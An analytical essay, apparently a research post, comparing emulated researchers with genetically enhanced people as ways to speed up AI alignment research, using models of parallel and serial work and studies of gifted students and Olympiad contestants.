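Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, proposed a different thought experiment. Suppose a computer emulated Einstein's brain at a thousand times its original speed, starting with what he knew about physics in 1904. It would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. After a year, it would have done a thousand years of thinking at Einstein's peak.

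The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that speed helps little in the search for a scientific theory, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If a theory is a series of choices between two options, each extra choice doubles the number of possible theories. Searching a thousand times faster therefore only makes it possible to cover theories about ten choices longer. Pinker concluded that progress depends on searching the right small subset of theories, which takes better thinking.

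A small improvement in judgement can greatly shorten such a search. If a problem involves 20 choices with four options each, there are about a trillion combinations. Someone who can see which two options are hopeless at each choice has only about a million combinations left to try, which shortens the search as much as thinking a million times faster would.

Aaronson answered that his emulation already had Einstein's judgement, with speed added. He granted that Einstein might not have achieved much more in a thousand years than he did in his lifetime, but considered this a radical view that should not be the default. Copies of today's best alignment researchers would also keep their originals' judgement. They would succeed if that judgement already narrows the search enough for a few thousand more years of work to finish it.

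In a comment under the debate, the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave an example closer to Vinge's dog. He imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. Davis expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs, which suggests that there are thresholds among humans too. But he added that the scientist might have done as well as Einstein on an IQ test, so selecting genomes for test scores might not provide what the scientist lacked.

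Pinker raised a related doubt in a second exchange, which Aaronson published a month later as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker accepts that IQ is useful for comparing people, but he does not think it can usefully be extrapolated beyond the human range, just as an engineer could not use a magazine's overall score for cars to work out how to build a supercar. Aaronson had in mind someone as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann in insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. Enhancement might produce people like that, or it might produce people who are extremely good at tests but only somewhat better at research.

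### Search and threshold

These disputes come from two ways of picturing a hard problem. In the search picture, each year of a good researcher's work has some chance *p* of producing the answer. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* years of work is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In the threshold picture, anyone below a certain ability has almost no chance, so more copies of such a person add almost nothing.

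In the table, 100 and 1,000 researcher-years are the work twenty emulations running at five times human speed would do in one year and ten years. The last column is ten years of work by emulations on all the world's AI chips.

| Chance of success per researcher-year | After 100 years of work | After 1,000 | After 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
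| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Zero (below the threshold) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After 1,000 researcher-years without success, an outside observer would struggle to tell the last two rows apart, because a chance of one in 10 million would look just like zero. Past failure to solve alignment therefore cannot show that a threshold exists, though it counts against the more optimistic rows.

The table also overstates the case for emulation, because the years worked by identical copies are not independent. The successive years of a single fast mind are not independent either. Its later years may be more productive as it learns, or less productive as it runs out of ideas. Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years.

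If research works like a search, more time can make up for less ability, and vice versa. As long as the chance of success is small, doubling the researcher-years makes up for halving the chance of success in each one. A hundred enhanced people would match the twenty emulations in researcher-years, so the enhanced group would be more likely to succeed if its members were any better at the work. Emulations running on all the world's AI chips would supply a hundred times as many researcher-years, and enhanced researchers would then need a hundred times the emulations' chance of success per researcher-year to keep up.

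Whether they would have it depends on how quickly the chance rises with ability. Suppose the enhanced researchers are 3 SDs above the emulated ones. If each SD doubles the chance of success in a given year, the enhanced researchers are only eight times as likely to succeed. A factor of five per SD makes them 125 times as likely, and a factor of ten makes them 1,000 times as likely. The two groups break even at a factor of about 4.6. Nobody has measured this factor for a problem like alignment. If it is large enough, there is a threshold in practice, even though no one's chance is exactly zero.

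A problem can also be partly a search and partly a threshold. Suppose that solving alignment takes three new ideas, and that today's best researchers could find two of them in a few hundred researcher-years but would never find the third. Emulations of those researchers would find the first two quickly and then get stuck. Their work would still be useful, because an enhanced researcher would later have only one idea left to find.

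Researchers can sometimes lower a threshold too. Multiplying large numbers takes considerable skill in Roman numerals, but schoolchildren can do it in Arabic numerals. Deutsch's point about the pencil is most persuasive here. Emulated researchers could spend centuries of subjective time improving notation, software and textbooks, which might help them understand an idea that was once too complicated for them. They could do this only if they could see what kind of tool would help.

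A threshold would also make copying different from hiring. A thousand people hired from the population would vary in ability, so a few might be above the threshold, but a thousand copies would all be on the same side of it as the original. Training the copies differently would help only if the original's training had held him back, as it may have for Davis's mediocre scientist.

### From dogs to people

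The dog example is persuasive because we already know that dogs are below the threshold for human insight. Deutsch told Patel that a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself until it comes free, since it has no concept of temporarily making things worse to get out. A faster dog would shake faster, but it still could not write down what it tried or learn algebra from another dog, so its knowledge would not build up over a thousand years as human research can.

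A researcher at +4 SD already has language, writing and mathematics, and can often follow an argument that she could not have thought of. The difference between her and someone at +7 SD is unlike the one between a dog and a person. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes Yudkowsky's view that the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense by any objective measure, such as the number of neurons or the evolutionary work it took, while the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial in comparison. If so, we can learn little about differences between people from Vinge's example, which relies on a much larger difference between species.

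But a small difference in the brain can make a large difference in what someone discovers. An average person's brain is very similar to Einstein's, yet few people would expect them to discover general relativity in a lifetime, and nobody can test whether a thousand years would be enough. Vinge's dog shows that some thresholds exist, but whether alignment has one between +4 and +7 SD depends on how people of different abilities perform.

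## Models of research done in parallel and in sequence

Suppose researchers as able as today's could solve alignment if they had enough time. How soon their emulations would finish then depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel and how much must be done in sequence.

### A thousand years of work

In 2022, Soares proposed a toy model in which aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each. People can also work on these four at the same time, but nobody can finish one in under 25 years, because each step in a piece depends on the one before.

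A team of *n* researchers working at *s* times human speed needs at least 1,000 ÷ (*n* × *s*) calendar years to do all the work and at least 25 ÷ *s* to finish the longest piece. The project takes whichever is longer. Forty people at ordinary speed need 25 years by either calculation. Four of them take the long pieces, and the other 36 do five short pieces each. A thousand people would also need 25 years, and more than 800 of them would have nothing to do.

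A thousand emulations at human speed would do no better. At five times human speed, a long piece takes five calendar years. Twenty such emulations supply 100 researcher-years per calendar year, so they would finish the whole project in ten years. Forty would finish in five. Fifty could do the total amount of work in four years, but the project would still take five because of the long pieces. It would also take five years with the 2,000 emulations that all the world's AI chips might run.

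Enhanced people can shorten a long piece only by being better at it. The table is based on the assumptions that a hundred of them finish every piece in half or a fifth of the usual time, and that they need 25 years to grow up and train.

| Workforce | Calendar years to finish | If one long piece is beyond researchers of present ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 people | 25 | never |
| 1,000 people, or 1,000 emulations at human speed | 25 | never |
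| 20 emulations at 5 times human speed | 10 | never |
| 40 or more emulations at 5 times human speed | 5 | never |
| 100 enhanced people, twice as quick | 12.5 (37.5 from birth) | 12.5 (37.5 from birth) |
| 100 enhanced people, five times as quick | 5 (30 from birth) | 5 (30 from birth) |

If today's researchers can do every piece, forty of them could start when the enhanced children are born and finish just as the children are ready to join in, so enhancement would add nothing. But if one long piece is beyond today's researchers, only the enhanced group ever finishes. The emulations' times in the table are counted from when they first run, which may be decades away.

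Soares defends the claim that alignment has a large serial part, but he did not derive his figures of 900 and 100 from data. He expects the work of observing how AI systems behave to divide well, because many people can do it at once, and work that needs a new theoretical framework to divide badly. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without spending years alone reworking the basic concepts. One reader objected that these examples all come from mathematics and theory, and that engineers divide work well, citing the pace of invention in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, since nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle.

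The toy model also assumes that everyone knows from the start which long pieces the solution needs. If they don't, a large workforce helps more. Suppose there are 80 candidate pieces of 25 years each, and only four turn out to matter. Trying them all brings the total to 2,900 researcher-years. Forty emulations at five times human speed would then need 14.5 years, but 2,000 could start on every candidate at once and still finish in five years.

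### What each extra researcher adds

Growth economists model the same difficulty with a smooth curve. In their idea-production function, the rate of progress is proportional to *R*^λ, where *R* is the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is lower. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes", because people who work at the same time partly repeat each other's work. The full equation is d*A*/d*t* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β), where *A* is the level of knowledge, δ is a constant and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find.

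Estimates of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many published estimates and got an average of about 0.2. Estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure research effort by labour, which is closer to adding emulations. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, interprets their result as a sign that researchers cannot easily work in parallel.

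People who forecast the effects of AI use higher values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes λ to be 0.75, following an assumption by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and cites work by Jones and Williams that puts it above 0.5. For research on AI software, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses 0.6, and a footnote admits that there is no good evidence its authors know of for the value. The choice makes a large difference:

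| λ | Progress with 100 times the researchers | Researchers needed for 10 times the progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times | 100,000 times as many |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times as many |
| 0.6 | 16 times | 46 times as many |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 22 times as many |
| 1 | 100 times | 10 times as many |

This penalty doesn't apply to speed as long as the researchers never have to wait for anything outside their own heads. A team that runs five times faster does five years of its usual work in one year, so *n* researchers running at *s* times human speed make *s* × *n*^λ times as much progress as one ordinary researcher. At λ = 0.5, twenty emulations at five times human speed make about 22 times as much progress, while a hundred emulations at human speed make only 10 times as much, although both groups supply 100 researcher-years per year.

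It is less clear where ability belongs in the formula. Suppose every member of a team is replaced by someone ten times as productive. If each newcomer counts as ten researchers, the exponent applies to her too, and at λ = 0.5 the team's progress rises only 3.2-fold. But ten colleagues might step on each other's toes by repeating each other's work, whereas one very able person doesn't repeat her own. Treating ability like speed gives the full tenfold gain, which seems closer to the truth for work that one person does alone.

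The historical estimates of λ may be too low for emulations. As research grew, it drew in less able people, which would make adding researchers look less useful than adding equally able ones. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, used earnings data to estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, this decline accounts for about half of the apparent stepping on toes, so λ should be closer to 1 for AI researchers, whose ability need not fall as their number grows. The same argument would cover copies of one good researcher. However, Ekerdt and Wu did not measure λ. They assumed it was 1 and used the correction to re-estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find. Copies also start with the same ideas about what to try next, so they should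 repeat each other's work more than different people would, unless someone assigns them different tasks.

### A limit on how many can help

All these figures extend a curve far beyond the data behind it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a logarithmic curve, which would apply if researchers took up the most divisible tasks first, leaving less and less for later recruits to do. If λ is 0.75, the two curves have the same slope at today's number of researchers, so they would be hard to tell apart using recent data. With 100 times as many researchers, the logarithmic curve gives 4.5 times the progress instead of 32, and with ten million times as many, about 13 times instead of nearly 180,000.

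Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that useful research effort has a limit at any given moment, however many researchers there are. He gives the example of doubling productivity at a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them over several rounds. Yet a formula with any fixed λ above zero implies that enough engineers could. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, therefore proposes that useful research effort equals the number of researchers available or the number that existing tools can keep busy at once, whichever is smaller. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise the second number by letting engineers test many changes in parallel.

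He thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, we can learn little about where the ceiling is from the history economists use to estimate λ. Automated research could reach the ceiling by adding researchers much faster than anyone improves the tools for dividing their work. In his model of AI systems that improve themselves, a ceiling that rises too slowly delays runaway progress, and one that rises even more slowly prevents it.

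Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than human ones, because new instances start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Emulated copies would have part of this advantage because they would begin with the same memories, but after a few months apart they would have to explain their work to each other in words, as people do. So copying might raise the ceiling once, but raising it further would take new methods of organising research.

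He notes that hardly anyone has studied how high the ceiling is. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing how much they achieve in a fixed time. The ceiling would be near the point where additional agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. Twenty emulations are probably well below it, since many research fields keep far more people busy than that. With 2,000, the ceiling matters much more, and most of the computing power might be better used for speed, if the hardware allows it.

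### Tasks that more researchers cannot do

The standard formula also implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, which researches AI policy, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the formula, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli considers implausible (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026).

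His alternative divides research into tasks, and extra output on one task makes up only poorly for a shortage on another. AI systems can do a share α of the tasks, and people have to do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, *L* people can achieve no more than *L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) people could without AI. Here σ measures how well one task's output substitutes for another's, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The ceiling is about six times what the people would achieve alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90% of them.

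The same equation can describe emulations working with enhanced people. Suppose copies of today's researchers can do 90% of the tasks in alignment and only enhanced people can do the other 10%. Without enhanced people, no number of emulations would achieve anything. With enough emulations to help them, ten enhanced people could do as much as 3,700 enhanced people working without emulations. On these assumptions, a project that already had emulations would gain enormously from a few enhanced researchers, and a project with ten enhanced researchers would gain far more from adding emulations than from adding ten more enhanced researchers.

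*Does AI speed up research* describes a model in which Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compare research to apple picking. An AI agent picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had overlooked, and leaves the rest. More agents with the same reach would only pick the low apples sooner. But both models treat a worker's reach as fixed, and researchers sometimes invent tools that extend their reach, such as Arabic numerals for multiplication.

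### Waiting for experiments

Faster thinking does not make an experiment finish sooner. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl formulated for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors, gives the effect on a whole project. If researchers spend a share *w* of the project's time waiting, thinking *s* times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*).

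If a researcher spends 30% of her time waiting for experiments, thinking five times faster reduces the other 70% to 14%. The project then takes 44% as long, so she makes progress about 2.3 times faster. Even with unlimited thinking speed, she would still have to wait for the experiments, which limits her to about 3.3 times her original pace. If she waited only 10% of the time, she would progress about 3.6 times faster by thinking five times faster, and at most 10 times faster with unlimited speed.

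In Soares's model, a 25-year piece of research that is 30% waiting contains 7.5 years of waiting and 17.5 years of thought. Emulations at five times human speed would need 11 years to finish it, instead of the five they would need if it were all thought, so they would not finish within a ten-year halt. They would need about nine years at ten times human speed, and still seven and a half at a thousand times. Doing other work while they wait would help them finish the short pieces sooner, but would not shorten the long one.

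The 30% is only an illustration, and the true share must vary widely within alignment. Someone working out what it would mean for a system to have the right goals may hardly need experiments, while someone testing a training method has to wait for the training to finish. In the economist Benjamin Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), how far AI can speed up a field depends on the share of tasks it does, how well it does them, and how strong such bottlenecks are.

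Researchers could also spend less time waiting for experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of research on designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. Old data and simulations could also help. Emulations could cut the wait by thinking longer about each experiment, and enhanced people by judging better which ones to run. An enhanced team that needed half as many experiments and half as much thought would finish the 25-year piece in 12.5 years, close to the emulations' 11.

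Emulations would run on chips that experiments on AI systems also need. Forethought attributes half of progress in AI software to researchers' thinking and half to computing power for experiments, which lowers the exponent on the number of researchers from 0.6 to 0.3. A hundred times the researchers with no extra computing power would then make only about four times the progress. Emulations would make less progress than that if they took chips from the experiments, whereas enhanced people would leave those chips free.

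### A year in a sealed room

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the writer Gwern Branwen uses a thought experiment about a room from an anime series to work out which kinds of research gain from speed. Two people can live through a year in the room while one day passes outside, and nothing can go in or out until the year is over. Medical researchers could not run a drug trial from inside, because the patients are outside. Pure mathematicians might benefit, as might financial analysts who can bring all their data. But most researchers would soon need something they had not packed, such as a colleague's answer to an email. They could also easily spend the year on a mistake, with nobody outside to criticise their work. They would age a year for each day that passed outside, so anyone who used the room to earn a dozen doctorates would come out middle-aged. Gwern concludes that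 such a room would have surprisingly few uses.

He thinks emulations would avoid most of these problems. They could communicate with the outside world, although at 365 times human speed a web page that takes a second to load would seem to take six minutes. They could switch tasks while waiting, or slow themselves down. They could rely on the world's power stations and factories, and their bodies would not age. At five times human speed the isolation would be mild, since a colleague's next-day reply would seem to take five days.

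However, the emulations could still be short of outside criticism. Two thousand emulations would write far more than human colleagues could read, so the emulations would have to rely mostly on each other to find their mistakes.

### Growing old without ageing

In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says emulations could work usefully for perhaps one subjective century, though elsewhere he has allowed a few centuries. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he explained that by then their minds would be too fragile to compete with younger ones. At five times human speed, a century of thought takes 20 calendar years.

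Human careers offer some support for this worry, though on a shorter timescale. In *Publish or Perish*, Yu, Marschke and colleagues studied 5.6 million biomedical articles and found that the quality of scientists' research declines steadily over their careers. The decline is easy to miss because more able scientists keep publishing for longer. How far it would carry over to emulations depends on its causes. A copy would keep settled habits of thought but could avoid an ageing body or time spent running a laboratory, and the article counts alone can't show how much each contributes.

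After working on one of Soares's long pieces, a researcher scanned at 45 would have the experience of a 70-year-old. After a ten-year halt at five times human speed, she would have that of a 95-year-old. Operators could go back to an earlier version, since Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford a saved copy at least every five subjective minutes. The restored 45-year-old would then have to learn what her older self had discovered. That might take a few months if the older self could write it down clearly, but much longer if it was a way of thinking that took decades to develop.

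Soares's reason for expecting long serial pieces makes this harder. He thinks technical fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation learns enough from them to understand the problem and is young enough to replace them. He considers 25 years fast for this process, which may have to happen several times. A restored copy of a researcher is as old as the researcher was when scanned, and has already learned the old concepts. Operators could get around this by emulating promising students as well as established researchers. Enhanced people would be a new generation anyway, so the years they spend growing up, a disadvantage everywhere else, would be part of what makes them useful here.

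### More attempts at the same problem

Adding researchers has another advantage, which formulas for average progress leave out. If researchers make separate attempts at a problem and only the best one matters, more attempts give a better result even when the average attempt doesn't improve.

How much the best result improves with more attempts depends on how the quality of attempts varies. On a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few attempts are many times better than a typical one. If results twice as good are a quarter as common, the best result grows with the square root of the number of attempts, so 100 times as many attempts make it ten times better. If they are half as common,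 it grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

Enhancement would instead improve the average attempt. On the bell curve, raising the average by one SD makes 100 attempts as good as about 2,700 at the old level. In the heavy-tailed case with the square root, doubling the quality of every attempt only has the same effect as making four times as many attempts. The heavier the tail, the more easily copies can make up for lower ability.

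These figures assume independent attempts, but copies of one researcher would tend to try similar things. If three quarters of the variance on the bell curve comes from what the copies have in common, the best of 100 attempts is only 1.25 SDs above the mean. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Emulating a hundred different researchers would help more than emulating one of them a hundred times, even if the other 99 were slightly less able.

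Each attempt also takes time. If a serious attempt at alignment requires 25 years of continuous thought, a thousand emulations running at human speed would complete none during a ten-year halt. At five times human speed, they would complete two thousand if they never had to wait for an experiment.

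## What studies of exceptionally able people show

A hundred researchers enhanced by 3 SDs would keep up with emulations running on all the world's AI chips only if each SD raised the chance of success about 4.6-fold. Psychologists and economists have followed thousands of very able teenagers into adulthood, and their results give a rough idea of how much ability matters near the top of the existing range.

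According to the popular threshold hypothesis, extra intelligence stops helping people achieve more above a certain level. Stewart-Williams, in *the iq threshold hypothesis*, says this level is most often put at an IQ of 120. This differs from the threshold a hard problem might have, below which nobody can solve it. If the hypothesis were true, enhancement would be pointless, because alignment researchers are already well above its threshold.

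*A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* traces the idea to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who claimed only that a high IQ was almost necessary for producing many varied ideas but did not guarantee it. Later researchers turned this into the claim that, beyond some point, more intelligence stops helping. That claim was still respectable in 2005, when 79 scientists and university administrators wrote in *Science* that there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores have more successful scientific careers.

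### The top 1%

The main evidence against the hypothesis comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Ordinary school tests cannot distinguish among the most able children, who all score near the maximum. Stanley therefore gave 12- and 13-year-olds in the top 3% on school tests the SAT, an American college entrance exam meant for students four or five years older. The study now follows more than 5,000 people.

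*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) compared three groups of people who had scored in the top 1 in 100, 1 in 200 and 1 in 10,000 for their age. By age 33, about 25% of the first group, 30% of the second and 50% of the third had a doctorate (counting medical and law degrees), compared with about 1% of all Americans. If extra ability stopped helping once someone reached the top 1%, the three groups should have done equally well. But the study recruited them over a decade, so the later groups might have had better opportunities.

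To deal with this, Lubinski and Benbow also made comparisons within the first two groups. The top quarter had averaged 620 on the math SAT, and the bottom quarter 455. Twenty years later, people in the top quarter were more likely to have a doctorate, a patent or a tenured post at one of the 50 highest-ranked American universities. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021), a later review of more than 2,300 participants, found the same for scientific publications. If ability follows a bell curve, the top quarter of the top 1% averages only about 0.7 SD above the bottom quarter, so even a small difference at age 13 predicted different careers.

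*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* tested whether high scorers publish more only because they stay in education longer. It compared people with the same highest degree, using a sample of 1,586 people from the top 1%. Among those with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates, people with higher early scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

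These results rule out a ceiling at IQ 120, but they do not show a steep rise. Lubinski and Benbow's 2021 review gives the outcomes for two groups at the 1-in-10,000 level, one from SMPY and one from a similar talent search at Duke University:

| Outcome after about three decades | SMPY (320 people) | Duke (259 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |
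| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |

These people did far better than the general population, but most of them never published a paper or patented anything. Their tenure rates are also less impressive when compared with those of SMPY's ordinary top-1% groups. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, found that 4.1% of participants in those groups had tenure at a major research university, although they had about ten more years to earn it. On a bell curve, the top 1 in 10,000 are on average about 1.3 SDs above the top 1 in 100. The chance of tenure therefore rose by a factor of at most 1.6 per SD, and in the Duke group it barely rose. That is far below 4.6, though tenure depends on wanting an academic job as well as on research ability.

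Another comparison shows how much wanting to do technical work matters. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 people from SMPY's 1-in-10,000 group with 586 people who had been graduate students in leading American science, engineering and mathematics departments. By their mid-thirties, the two groups were about equally likely to have tenured or tenure-track jobs at top-50 universities. But 26.6% of the former graduate students had a patent, compared with 14.5% of the SMPY group and 19% of those in it who had qualified on their mathematics scores. The graduate students had already chosen technical careers, whereas fewer than half of the SMPY group worked as scientists, engineers or university teachers. Many of the others had gone into medicine, law or business.

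### Olympiad contestants

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) measures ability in a narrower group. Each country sends up to six school students, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000 and counted their mathematics publications and citations up to 2015. The average contestant scored 16 of the 42 points.

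Each extra point was associated with about 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations. Among contestants from the same country, the figure for citations was 4.3%. Points on harder problems predicted later success better than points on easier ones. There was no sign of a score above which extra points stopped mattering, even though nearly everyone in the sample was exceptional.

Part of the gain in citations comes from higher scorers being more likely to become mathematicians. Only about 22% of contestants earned a mathematics PhD, and each extra point raised that chance by about one percentage point. If contestants without a PhD had no citations, and each additional PhD was as productive as the average one, this would account for about four fifths of the gain. The remaining fifth, spread over only the contestants who became mathematicians, works out at roughly 3% more citations per point.

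The rise is steeper for the rarest achievements. Each extra point added about 0.03 percentage points to a contestant's chance of winning a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The average chance was 0.2%, so a contestant who scored ten points above average had a chance of about 0.5%, or two and a half times the average. This estimate is based on only about ten winners.

Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists with mathematicians who had never competed. Their sample included 145 gold medallists with mathematics PhDs and about 9,000 people with PhDs from ten leading departments. The gold medallists published more and were cited more, but the difference was much larger at the very top, where they were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal. Their earlier draft, *Talent matters* (2018), reported that 12 of the 22 people who won Fields Medals between 1994 and 2014 were former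 IMO medallists. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026), two of the four 2026 winners had won IMO gold.

The same pattern holds for other prizes. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) found that about 3 in 100 IMO gold medallists go on to win a major science prize, 60 times the rate for MIT alumni. A 2024 draft of the paper, which used 126 awards won between 2010 and 2023, gave a lower figure of one in 56 for gold medallists, compared with about one in 147 for silver medallists. Gold medallists were therefore 2.6 times as likely as silver medallists to win a major prize, although they had scored only a few points higher as teenagers.

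A 50-fold advantage in winning prizes does not mean 50 times as much good research, because the number of prizes is limited. The International Mathematical Union awards at most four Fields Medals every four years, and would award no more if every mathematician became twice as good. When a committee chooses between two excellent candidates, the slightly better one gets the whole medal, so small differences in quality can produce large differences in prizes. The Fields Medal also goes only to people under 40, which favours those who start early, as Olympiad medallists do.

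The choice of test matters too. According to the 2024 draft, former IMO contestants won 11 major prizes outside mathematics, more than former contestants in the physics or informatics Olympiads won in all fields combined. Former chemistry Olympiad contestants won one prize, and former biology Olympiad contestants won none. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang suggest that mathematics problems may capture abilities that matter across science, or that mathematics competitions draw on more students. Doing extremely well on a difficult test does not always predict discoveries, and nobody has shown which test, if any, predicts success in alignment research.

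### The case for a threshold

Supporters of a threshold can point to Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who both won the Nobel Prize in Physics after scoring too low as children to join Lewis Terman's study. Terman, a psychologist, began following about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs in the 1920s. Lubinski and Benbow reply that his test was mostly verbal and that a test of mathematical reasoning would certainly have picked out both boys. That is plausible, but neither took such a test at the time. Enhancement could run into the same problem if a laboratory selected genomes for the wrong mixture of abilities and missed the people it most wanted.

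The IQs of working scientists also seem to be far below +7 SD. *Talent matters* cites a 1961 estimate that people with physics PhDs have an average IQ of about 140, or +2.7 SD. If ordinary physicists are at that level, many important discoveries have probably come from people well below +4 SD.

But this would be true even if more ability always helped, because there are so many more people at the lower level. About 10.5 million people worldwide are between +3 and +4 SD, and about 250,000 are above +4. If each person in the higher group were ten times as likely to make a great discovery, the lower group would still make about 80% of the discoveries. To find out whether ability matters, we need to compare success rates at each level, as the SMPY and Olympiad studies do, instead of counting how many successful people come from each level.

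The same goes for prodigies with ordinary careers. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, some researchers cite Terman's study as evidence that high ability does not guarantee eminence. 97 out of 100 IMO gold medallists never win a major prize, which supports this view and Guilford's original claim that intelligence is not sufficient. But a low success rate can still be many times higher than everyone else's.

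The better argument on this side is that interest, training and commitment also matter a great deal. The graduate students who patented more than the 1-in-10,000 group had all three as well as ability. Emulation could copy all of these from a researcher who had them, but genetic selection for test scores mostly could not supply them.

### Talent, training and opportunity

None of these studies measures talent alone. A teenager who scores well at the IMO may have had better teachers or practised for years. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 620 gifted students from 44 countries. It compared an 18-week course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, with independent study. Students who engaged fully with the course gained an estimated 0.66 standard deviations in learning. Among students who later reached the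 IMO, those assigned to the course did better on combinatorics problems. Part of the difference between high and low scores therefore comes from training, which changing someone's genome would not provide.

Opportunity after the competition also matters. In *Invisible Geniuses*, contestants from low-income countries later had 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. A 12-point difference in score goes with a citation gap of about the same size.

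A medal could also contribute to later success by bringing opportunities that a contestant would not otherwise have had. *Talent matters* tested this by comparing contestants who just reached the score for a medal with those who just missed it. The two groups had nearly equal scores, so any later difference between them would probably be due to the medal. Agarwal and Gaule found no difference, which makes it unlikely that the medal itself explains much of medalists' later success.

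SMPY has a similar problem because it was set up to help gifted children as well as to study them. A reader of Stewart-Williams's post relays the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95% of the participants in one SMPY study had some form of accelerated schooling. This weakens comparisons with the general public, who rarely get such help. It weakens comparisons within the top 1% less, because many of those participants had access to the same programmes, although the highest scorers may still have received more attention.

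### Ten more points

We can use the Olympiad results to estimate roughly how much time a gain in ability is worth. If each point multiplies citations by 1.045, ten points multiply them by 1.045¹⁰, or about 1.55, so a contestant who scored 30 would have about 55% more citations than one who scored 20.

| Difference in score | Publications | Citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 1.03 times | 1.05 times |
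| 10 points | 1.3 times | 1.55 times |
| 26 points (average to perfect) | 1.9 times | 3.1 times |
| 42 points (zero to perfect) | 2.9 times | 6.4 times |

If a mathematician's citations rise in proportion to working time, the contestant who scored 20 could catch up by working 55% longer. Running at five times human speed would make up for a gap of about 37 points, nearly the whole range of the competition. Emulation would therefore be a good substitute for ability in the kind of work that citations measure. The IMO also rewards speed, since contestants have four and a half hours for each set of three problems. Someone who would have solved a problem by the next morning gets no credit, so part of high scorers' advantage may be speed, which emulations would have anyway.

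Converting points into SDs is harder, because nobody knows how many SDs of general ability separate a contestant with no points from one with a perfect score. If the gap is 1 SD, citations rise more than sixfold per SD, above the factor of 4.6 that enhanced researchers would need. If it is 2 SDs, citations rise only 2.5-fold per SD. Citations are also a poor proxy for solving alignment. A paper that improves a known method can collect as many as one that introduces a new way of thinking, so someone with 55% more citations may have done more of the same kind of work.

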